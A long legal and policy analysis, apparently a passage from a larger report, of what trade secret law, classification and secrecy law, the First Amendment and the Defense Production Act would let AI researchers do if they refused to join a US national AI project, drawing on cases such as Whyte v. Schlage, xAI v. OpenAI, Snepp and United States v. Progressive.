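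Employers have used the inevitable disclosure doctrine less than lawyers expected in 1995, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Posts tagged PepsiCo Inc. v. Redmond*. California rejects the doctrine. Doug Whyte was a vice president at the lock maker Schlage, where he was responsible for sales to Home Depot. In 2000, its rival Kwikset hired him for almost the same job. He had signed a confidentiality agreement with Schlage but no noncompete. Schlage accused him of stealing secrets, including a copy of its Home Depot agreement on a disk, and he denied it. When a judge ordered him to return any confidential material, he handed over a garbage bag of shredded documents and a bag of destroyed disks.

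In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeals court refused to keep Whyte out of his new job. It had serious concerns about the evidence, but the trial judge had resolved the disputed facts in his favor. It also held that the inevitable disclosure doctrine would impose an "after-the-fact" noncompete without the employee's consent.

California judges can still stop "threatened" misuse of a secret. In 2008 a state appeals court held that possessing secrets is not a threat by itself, so the employer must also show something like past misuse, an intention to use them or a refusal to give them back. This weakens an earlier argument by Tyler Paetkau, a lawyer who represents employers. In FindLaw's *California Court Rejects “Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine” But Acknowledges Availability of Injunctive Relief*, he argues that the difference between threatened misuse and inevitable disclosure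 is nearly one of wording, since the same evidence of similar duties and dishonest conduct could prove either. That was a reasonable reading soon after the ruling that rejected the doctrine.

### The federal limit

Congress set a similar limit in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets trade secret owners sue under federal law. An injunction under the act may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". Any conditions it places on the new job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows". It also may not conflict with state laws, such as California's, that bar restraints on practicing a lawful profession.

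The Act leaves state remedies in place, however, so an employer in Illinois can still sue under state law and cite *PepsiCo*. The location of a national project would therefore matter to its staff because of trade secret law as well as noncompete rules.

### Suits between AI companies

Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* cites lawyers who say that AI companies increasingly bring these suits against competitors and former employees, partly because other intellectual property law gives AI little protection. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who planned to join OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or other competitors. The emergency order did not establish that he misused anything, but it shows that an accusation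 of copying can delay a move even in California.

xAI did worse against OpenAI itself, which it sued that September. It pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time and accused two of them of stealing source code while they were already talking to an OpenAI recruiter, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*. So this claim also involved files. Lin dismissed it in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged that OpenAI did anything wrong. The next month she refused to give xAI six months to look for more evidence. OpenAI had called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

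xAI then rewrote the complaint around Li. On June 15 Lin dismissed it for good, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have, as Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Asking a new hire to talk about past work, she ruled, does not amount to encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). That helps companies that recruit from rivals, but it does less for the recruits, who remain liable for whatever they took or revealed.

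A dispute between Apple and OpenAI was still open in October 2026. Apple had sued OpenAI, its hardware startup io Products and two former Apple employees, alleging a coordinated scheme to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices. Apple later said at least 11 more people had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Keeping information suggests documents, but using it could include relying on memory. OpenAI then filed its own case, alleging that an employee had shown Apple's senior leadership 1,000 files about an unreleased product (Canadian HR Reporter's *OpenAI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026)). Apple said there was no evidence for this.

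These suits are mostly about copied material, and none has produced a ruling that a researcher broke the law by remembering something. That may be because cases about remembered secrets rarely reach court, or because such secrets are hard to detect. A company can find a download in its computer logs, but it would have to infer from a rival's product that someone had passed on an idea in conversation.

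### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and data center software to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*. He copied the material into Apple's Notes app and saved it as PDFs. During the same period, he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and was founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

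In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft will do so. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June but threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

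Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

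The acquittal matters to anyone considering a move abroad, because it means a commercial theft does not become espionage just because the destination is China. But the theft law still applies to conduct anywhere in the world by American citizens and permanent residents, and by anyone who commits part of the offense in the United States.

### If the government owned the secrets

In a contractor consortium, the lab would probably keep its secrets and could sue as it does now. The government might also be able to sue, because federal law counts a licensee of a trade secret as an owner. Taking a contractor's files can also lead to prosecution for trade secret theft without any charge of mishandling classified information. Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at a Southern California company, pleaded guilty to one count of that crime after transferring more than 3,600 files. They included technology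 developed for the government to detect missile launches, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He received 46 months in prison, nearly four times Ding's sentence, though other differences between the cases may explain the gap.

If the government bought a lab, it would probably acquire the lab's secrets and the right to enforce its confidentiality agreements. A refuser who had resigned a month earlier would then owe the government the same duty of confidentiality. If the project merged several labs, one owner would hold secrets that used to belong to competitors. That owner might sue more readily than a private lab, which has to recruit from its rivals and may not want a reputation for suing people who leave.

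State ownership could also create a gap in federal trade secret law. A private owner can sue under federal law only if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, and the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) describes a similar requirement for the crime of theft. A lab that sells chatbots easily meets these requirements, but a project that built models only for the government might not. The espionage offense has no commerce requirement, but as Ding's case shows, prosecutors must prove the connection to a foreign government.

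The attorney general can already ask a judge to stop violations of the trade secret statute, even when the government does not own the secret. An archived manual, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Proceedings*, recommends this when a criminal investigation is under way or when the conduct does not warrant prosecution. The 2016 limit on job restrictions applies to suits by owners and does not expressly cover suits by the attorney general. The attorney general would still have to show a violation, and knowing a secret is not itself a violation. Other criminal laws punish stealing government property and forbid federal employees to reveal trade secrets they learn on the job. If the information was classified, secrecy law would apply too.

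Prosecution would probably replace many civil suits against people who joined a state-run project and took files. It is much less suited to people who refused to join. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the person knowingly took or passed on a secret, intending to benefit someone else economically and knowing that it would hurt the owner. A civil suit requires less proof and can succeed without that intent.

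Federal law also gives people immunity from trade secret liability when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This would help a researcher who reported illegal conduct at a lab in this way, but not one who told the press that a lawful project was dangerous. The immunity doesn't authorize anyone to disclose classified information.

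### The researcher who takes nothing

If a researcher returns every device, keeps no files, is honest about the new job and joins a rival in San Francisco, a court applying California law or the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 could not keep them out of the job solely because of what they know. It could forbid them to use particular secrets for as long as those stay secret. With evidence of a real threat, it might also keep them off a closely similar project for a while.

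Departing researchers could still be sued. Each side normally pays its own lawyers, and a researcher can recover fees only if the trade secret's owner sued in bad faith. In *FLIR Systems v. Parrish* (2009), a California appeals court upheld an award of about $1.6 million to two former officers of a thermal imaging company, which had sued them over a planned business without evidence that they had misused its secrets. The ruling discourages weak suits, but an innocent researcher might have to spend a similar sum before recovering it. An owner has three years to sue after it discovers the misuse, or should have discovered it, so a researcher who isn't sued in the first year could still be sued later.

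A new employer faces larger sums. Damages can cover the owner's losses and the rival's gains, and a judge can add up to twice that amount for willful and malicious misuse. In 2018, Uber settled a trade secret suit by Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, for shares worth about $245 million. The departing engineer had downloaded thousands of files, so the settlement is a poor guide to the cost of hiring a more careful researcher. Large labs can pay a new hire's legal bills and assign them to different work for a few months. A ten-person startup might decide it couldn't afford even a weak lawsuit from a national project, and hire someone else.

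## Secrecy law and knowledge already in a researcher's head

How far secrecy law covers what a researcher already knows depends mostly on whether they have signed a secrecy agreement with the government. A company can release its own trade secrets or decide they are no longer worth protecting, but no employer can permit a researcher to reveal classified information, and the duty to protect it continues after the job ends.

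### Researchers who signed an agreement

Everyone who receives classified information must first sign a nondisclosure agreement. The standard form binds the signer for life unless the government releases them in writing, and it gives the government any money they earn by revealing secrets. People who handle the most closely guarded intelligence material also agree to prepublication review, so they must submit books, articles and talks on related subjects to officials before showing them to anyone without clearance. A national project would probably require this review too, because Aschenbrenner expects the core team to work in a SCIF, a facility designed to protect that kind of material.

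Frank Snepp, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer who served in Vietnam, promised in 1968 to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the American evacuation of Saigon, without submitting it for review. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court still awarded it all his profits, by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that Snepp had breached a duty of trust, and that the CIA could not protect its sources if former officers decided for themselves what was safe to print. In 2020 a federal court applied the same remedy to Edward Snowden, who had worked for the CIA and for contractors of the National Security Agency, awarding the government more than $5 million from his memoir and speeches.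 A researcher who left a national project and published a harmless memoir without review could also lose the income.

In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the CIA could censor a former officer's writing only to remove properly classified material, and not information the officer had obtained from public sources. But a researcher might join the project with an idea about training models, see the project classify the same idea, and later quit. Unless they had published the idea or written it down before joining, they would struggle to show that they hadn't learned it on the project. Someone who expects to object therefore keeps more freedom by refusing before signing anything than by joining and resigning.

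### What the government can classify

People who never signed owe the government much less. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. The order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to the information, so an official cannot gain control of a private discovery by declaring it dangerous. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, and an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do.

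Frontier AI research would easily fit the categories, which include cryptology and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". The order also forbids officials to classify basic research "not clearly related to the national security", but that clause would protect little of a frontier lab's work if officials already saw AI as a military technology. A refuser's main protection is the ownership rule. If a private lab developed a training method with its own money and a former employee remembers it, the order does not cover that knowledge, however dangerous officials think the method is.

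If a national project took the form of a contractor consortium, the labs would produce new research for the government, so officials could classify it. Obama's classification order also requires contractors and grant recipients to protect any information they produce that they think should be classified and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. If the government bought a lab outright, it could classify the lab's older methods too. Researchers who had already left would then know classified information without having signed a secrecy agreement with the government.

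It is uncertain whether researchers could go to prison for sharing what they already know. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to willfully pass national defense information to people not entitled to receive it, and it applies to people without clearances. But courts have generally required prosecutors to show that the government kept the information closely guarded, which would be difficult for a method developed by a private company and known at several labs. In 2005 prosecutors charged two pro-Israel lobbyists, neither of them a government employee, with conspiring to obtain and pass on defense information. They dropped the case in 2009 after rulings that made it harder to prove.

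University research has some extra protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls*, the government's policy is to classify federally funded academic research if it poses a security threat and otherwise leave it unrestricted. The policy comes from a 1985 presidential directive on "fundamental research". The directive's definition, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007), covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. It would not cover most of a frontier lab's unpublished work, and Congress could override the directive.

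### Restricted Data and patent secrecy orders

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the ownership rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act, "Restricted Data" covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and its use to generate energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it, without any decision by an official. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, explains that the rule covers discoveries made in private laboratories and even by a person working alone. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

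Communicating Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The attorney general can also ask a judge to stop a person who is about to break the law. Methods for training AI models are not Restricted Data, so a researcher could explain how to train a language model without disclosing any. Zhang and Henderson think some model outputs could be Restricted Data, and perhaps even the weights of an openly released model if people could extract weapon designs from them.

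Patent secrecy orders can cover any subject, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defense agencies can inspect patent applications, and if an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it repeatedly. Inventors who disobey can lose their patent rights and face up to two years in prison. The law also lets inventors claim compensation for their losses if they obey the order.

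In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on his patent application for a cipher device. He and the university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months. A frontier researcher could avoid such an order by not filing a patent application. Labs already keep many of their best methods as trade secrets, so secrecy orders would apply to few of them.

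### When a judge can stop publication

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, limits all these rules. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three, to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Lawyers have treated that phrase as the test for prior restraint ever since. But Stewart and Justice Byron White, who was also in the majority, left open the possibility of prosecuting the newspapers afterward.

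Eight years later the government met the test, at least for a while. The freelance writer Howard Morland had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish his article. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren of Wisconsin blocked publication. The government argued that although much of the material was public, Morland had combined concepts no one had disclosed together before. Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers because those were history, while Morland's article could help another country build a bomb and was specifically covered by a statute. According to Zhang and Henderson, Warren seemed to treat the danger of the information as enough to show that the publisher had reason to believe it would cause harm.

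The magazine appealed, but in September 1979 a Madison newspaper published a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court decided it. No higher court has ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The injunction had blocked the article for about six months, which would be a long delay in AI research.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a license to publish it because the rules classed encryption as a munition. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled that computer source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999, by two votes to one, but withdrew its opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the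 rules before the rehearing. The appeals court's reasoning is therefore influential but not binding, although a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

A researcher who explains an idea to a colleague or writes it up in a paper has a stronger claim to protection than Bernstein did, because an explanation in English is clearly speech, whereas judges have had to consider whether software is speech or a tool.

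### Could Congress classify AI research?

Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D*, the most detailed analysis of this question, that officials have no existing authority to classify AI research. Their doubts deserve some weight because they work at AI safety organizations and consider research classification a sound policy. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court relied on in 2022, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Defense Production Act does not give that permission, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for the government, not to stop people from publishing.

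A new statute would solve that problem but not the First Amendment one. Mark and Scher expect the courts to protect academic AI research fully and commercial research probably somewhat less. They think the First Amendment protects methods that people write down and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. A secrecy label on a method would not restrain anyone until the government went to court to stop someone from publishing. The government would then have to overcome the presumption against prior restraint by showing direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and a general appeal to national security would not be enough.

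Mark and Scher's main doubt is about evidence. The destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was well known when Judge Warren ruled, but AI had not demonstrated comparable destruction when they wrote in September 2025. The government would have a better case today against publishing some specific findings, such as a way to break encryption that banks still use. Its case against publishing a training method would be weaker, because a reader would still need chips, data and months of work before the method could hurt anyone. Judges might be more receptive if the method let people with ordinary hardware build a dangerous model.

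Congress could try to avoid the problem by punishing disclosure afterward instead of stopping it in advance. A court would probably still demand a compelling reason and a narrow law. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), however, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups how to use international law, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher use the case to defend licensing of AI models, and it would help prosecutors here. But it concerned people working directly with foreign terrorist groups, so it would be a much stronger basis for punishing a researcher who privately coached a hostile government's lab than one who published a paper. Export rules already restrict sharing some technology with foreigners.

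Any scheme would also take time to set up. Going by the periods Mark and Scher list, White House review and public comment could delay an agency's detailed rules by about seven or eight months. Congress could waive those steps, and even if it didn't, the exception for military matters might apply. A long debate in Congress would still give researchers time to publish first.

### The NSA's request about cryptography

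In the autumn of 2026 the US government tried to control one kind of AI research without a new law. According to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing center that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption, and the administration asked them to pause that work. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them did. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that all three paused. One source said Anthropic had held off since October, and Google's cryptography research came almost to a standstill in November.

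In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, reported them promptly to the government, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. But they announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

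The NSA is considering formal rules, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work and a requirement to show the agency significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them, according to Geo News. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

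As far as anyone has reported, the labs' employees had no secrecy agreement with the government over this work, but the government's request could affect them without one. Their employers decide which projects get computing power, and confidentiality agreements stop employees from publishing what they found at work. A company that agrees to a government request can therefore silence its staff about its discoveries without a classification order. But the request does not bind a cryptographer who resigns and starts again from public knowledge, and an unwilling company could have refused it, at some risk to its relations with the government.

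Clearances would go further. One of Reuters' sources said officials might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. Officials may classify cryptology, but the ownership rule would still apply. The government could argue that the labs are its contractors, or that it acquired control when they handed over their findings. Neither argument is obviously right, since the companies say they found the weaknesses while testing their own unreleased models. The government would have a stronger case if the labs accepted the rules in a contract.

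### A training method that Congress makes secret

Suppose a researcher invents a much cheaper way to train AI models in January 2027. She works at her own small company, so no former employer can claim the method as a trade secret. She describes the basic idea in a public talk but keeps the details to herself. In January 2028 Congress passes a law, modeled on the rules for Restricted Data, that makes training methods of this kind secret regardless of who invented them. She has never signed a secrecy agreement and now wants to join a private lab outside the national project.

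A former colleague knows the same method but joined the project in 2027, signed the stricter agreement and quit after the law passed. The table compares what the two could do.

| Activity after the law takes effect | Never signed | Signed, then quit |
|---|---|---|
| Criticize the law without giving technical details | Lawful | Lawful, but reviewers may have to see the text first |
| Repeat what she said in the 2027 talk | Unsettled, but the government would have a weak case | Risky without approval |
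| Publish the details | Illegal under the statute, unless a court finds it unconstitutional | Also breaks the agreement and could cost any profits |
| Explain the details to a new employer's uncleared staff | Probably illegal under the statute | Illegal, and breaks the agreement |
| Use general skill at training models | Lawful | Lawful |

If a researcher described her method in a talk in 2027 and Congress later made disclosing it a crime, the Constitution would bar Congress from punishing her for the talk. Congress could punish her for repeating the details in 2028, even though she invented the method earlier, because the crime would be the new disclosure. If she announced a paper, the attorney general could ask a judge to block it. The government would have to explain what readers could do with the details that they could not do after hearing her talk. If she lost, she would generally have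 to obey the injunction while she appealed. The Supreme Court held in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) that people who ignore an injunction usually cannot defend themselves by arguing that it was unconstitutional.

A researcher's right to use a method she already knows would depend on the law's wording. A law that banned only communication would let her run experiments alone, but she could hardly use the method at a large lab without explaining it to her team. The lab might get permission to work on it with cleared staff. To join them, she would have to apply for a clearance and sign the secrecy agreement she had avoided, which would put her future writing under review. If she were not a US citizen, she might not get the clearance.

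A researcher bound by a secrecy law might be entitled to compensation, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property which the government must pay for if it takes them. It is unclear whether banning the owner from sharing a secret she still holds would count as taking it. She could also argue that the law was too vague to enforce, because a researcher who combines two published techniques might have no way of knowing whether she had created a secret, whereas physicists can usually tell whether they are describing a bomb.

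## Moving to another American AI company

A researcher who may lawfully use what they know still needs an employer that trains models. The number of such employers would depend on how much of the industry the project absorbed. The government could take over one frontier lab and leave its rivals alone, merge all the frontier labs, or reserve frontier training for the project.

### One lab taken over

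If the government took over a single lab, researchers who refused to take part could move to another, as many researchers already do. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to data from the firm Zeki published in Fortune (2026). Senior researchers move too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that in July Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, left it for Anthropic. These labs also have room for more people. In 2025, for each person who left such a role, Anthropic hired 22, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired three.

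A researcher's options would depend on which lab the government chose. A 2025 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to go the other way, according to Fortune (2025). For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. If the government chose Anthropic, Anthropic's staff would lose the employer that many of them had left other labs to join.

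SpaceX's purchase of Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026 is the closest recent case of a frontier lab changing owners. The Information reports that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on xAI's Grok models have since left, some for Meta and Thinking Machines Lab. That count includes layoffs and firings, so it does not measure how many people objected to the new owner. Musk controlled both companies, so the sale was a much smaller change than a government takeover would be.

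A researcher who changed labs would not need a clearance or have to work at a guarded site, but would still work for a company with military customers. OpenAI, Google and xAI have all accepted Pentagon terms like those Anthropic refused.

Officials might ask the remaining labs not to hire refusers. If the labs agreed to this among themselves, they would risk antitrust suits. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other companies end agreements not to recruit one another's staff, and four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle employees' claims. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that officials have approved for national defense, but nobody has tested whether it could cover agreements not to hire.

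If the frontier then moved to the rivals, as in jhallard's scenario, officials would have a reason to take them over too.

### All the frontier labs merged

Researchers' options would depend largely on which companies the merger covered. If it covered only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX would still have large computing clusters and strong reasons to hire, although Meta's expensive recruiting in 2025 did not help it catch up with the leading companies. If the merger also covered Meta and SpaceX, refusers who wanted to keep building general-purpose models would have to join or found startups.

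Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the best-known of these, Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion, the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). By April 2026, five of the founding group had gone to Meta, three had returned to OpenAI and one had joined xAI, according to The Next Web (2026). Lilian Weng, who left in July to return to OpenAI, was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. The company has still grown to more than 150 staff, over four times the number it started with, according to The American Bazaar, citing Business Insider.

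Its models are good but not at the frontier. Inkling, the first it trained from scratch, came out in July 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and adapt it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes it as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of training used data generated by other open models, including one from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

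In November the company announced Inkling 2 Small. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) reported that it scored 31 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 13 for the small model it replaced. That is an impressive gain within months. It would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once the company released the weights. But the best Chinese open models remain ahead of it, and they trail the leading American models by some months.

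Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, had raised about $7 billion by the summer of 2026 but listed only 33 people on LinkedIn, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Daniel Gross, one of its three founders, had left for Meta. SSI was valued at $32 billion and had no product or revenue when the chip maker Nvidia invested in it that July, Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. SSI said the deal would let it multiply its compute tenfold within a year. In late August, Globes expected a first model soon (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026). Until SSI releases one, outsiders cannot tell how close it is to the frontier.

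Both companies depend on a few very large suppliers. SSI relied mainly on Google's chips before the Nvidia deal, according to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026). *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that Thinking Machines was negotiating in September to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. Nvidia also invested in Reflection AI, a startup founded by two former DeepMind researchers, which raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models. A government that wanted to cut off these companies' chips would need to persuade only a few suppliers.

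If the established labs merged into one government program, startups would find it easier to hire but harder to get chips. Kahn and Goldman attribute the departures from Thinking Machines partly to larger and safer pay at the established labs, and a former OpenAI researcher told them that money was the main reason. A single program, probably with lower pay, would compete with startups far less for staff, and they might have hundreds of experienced researchers who had refused to join it to choose from. But Nvidia already puts the big labs first because they buy so many chips, and the merged program would buy more than any of them.

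Kahn and Goldman point out that young Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have built models competitive with those of the leading labs. So a new company can get close, at least where it does not have to outbid OpenAI and Meta for staff. However, a project that merged five labs to concentrate American talent would be unlikely to let a sixth overtake it. Researchers who refused to join could probably build good models without interference, but if their startup caught up, it would become the obvious next company for the project to absorb.

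### Frontier training reserved for the project

The government could also close this exit without nationalizing any lab or giving any researcher an order. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the project could use the president's allocation power under the Defense Production Act to monopolize the necessary compute, which could effectively ban frontier training anywhere else.

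Commerce Department rules already let officials make a supplier reserve capacity for defense orders, direct it to take or avoid particular actions, or cap how much of a resource may go to a given use. A cap on the chips that cloud companies could rent out for large training runs would come close to a ban. Researchers could still resign and join a startup, but the startup could not train a frontier model, and neither California's law on noncompetes nor the Thirteenth Amendment would help with that.

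New chips take months or years to arrive, as jhallard observes, but the government could reassign existing data centers to a new user within weeks. It might not need formal orders, because officials could pressure chip makers to change their delivery schedules, or pressure the authorities that approve power connections and building permits.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act allows such a monopoly, but says its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. One obstacle is that the Act bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its defense needs otherwise without seriously disrupting that market. Advanced AI chips probably qualify as scarce, and judges would be reluctant to second-guess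 his findings.

The president's purpose would be easier to challenge. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to restrict exports of masks and gloves that American hospitals needed. A project that took chips to use them would have a similar justification. If it took more than it could use, or left chips with their owners but capped what they could train, it would be using a supply law to forbid an activity. That would face the same major questions objection as an attempt to classify AI research under the Act. If the Act did not cover these measures, the president could not easily fall back on his own authority, because the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952.

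Startups that rent their compute would have little claim to compensation if the government took it over. In 1918 the government took a steel company's entire output of steel plate for the year, so a customer with a contract to buy some of it cheaply could not get it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but not taken it, and so owed the customer nothing. The Defense Production Act also protects suppliers from damages when they break a contract to obey an order. A company that owned its chips would have a much stronger claim to payment if the government seized them.

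Congress could avoid most of these doubts by requiring a license for large training runs. Either way, officials would have to monitor how cloud companies' customers use their chips, because the same data centers train models and run them for the public.

### What a ban would leave

A ban would need to define frontier training, most likely by the amount of computation used. President Biden's 2023 reporting rules, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

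Inkling gives an idea of how much would fall below that line. Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens (fragments of text and other data), and about 41 billion of its parameters are active for each token. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, which puts the main training run at about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, or roughly a ninth of the limit. Later stages of training added to that, but they would have had to use eight times as much computation as the main run to cross the line. If the project used Biden's figure, the lab could have trained Inkling lawfully.

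The limit would probably have to change over time, though. In the summer of 2026, Inkling-Small scored 40 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, one point below the full Inkling, with less than a third as many parameters, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*. As training becomes more efficient, outside companies could match older frontier models without exceeding the limit, so a government determined to keep its lead would have to keep lowering it.

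Adapting existing models needs far less computation. In a demonstration by Thinking Machines, Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a small Chinese model by itself in a little over four hours for $426, cutting that model's prediction errors by about 15%. Companies that build software for hospitals, law firms or engineers could hire many refusers to do similar work.

Companies in neighboring fields would also have room for these researchers. Periodic Labs, which former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers founded in 2025, uses AI and automated laboratories to look for new materials. Physical Intelligence, whose founders include several former Google researchers, makes software that controls robots. Ricursive Intelligence, founded by two researchers who had worked on chip design at Google, uses AI to design chips. A severe shortage of compute would hurt these companies too, but none has to train the largest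 language model to succeed.

Whether moving to another American company would satisfy a researcher depends on why they refused the project. Axios reports that top researchers care about access to compute, influence over what companies build and freedom to follow their own technical approach. A robotics startup can offer the last two, but it can't offer much to a safety researcher who wants to study the most dangerous systems, because those would all be inside the project. Working on open-weight models is an awkward choice for anyone who objects to military use, since the Pentagon can download them.

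### What would show that the exit is real

The best evidence would be an American startup that trained a model within two or three months of the leaders, without money or chips from its competitors. Anthropic fits only partly, because its founders left OpenAI and reached the frontier with billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, which also supply its computing power. SSI could come closer if its first model is strong, because its supplier, Nvidia, does not run a rival frontier lab. Even then, SSI's success would depend on one company's decision to sell it a very large computer.

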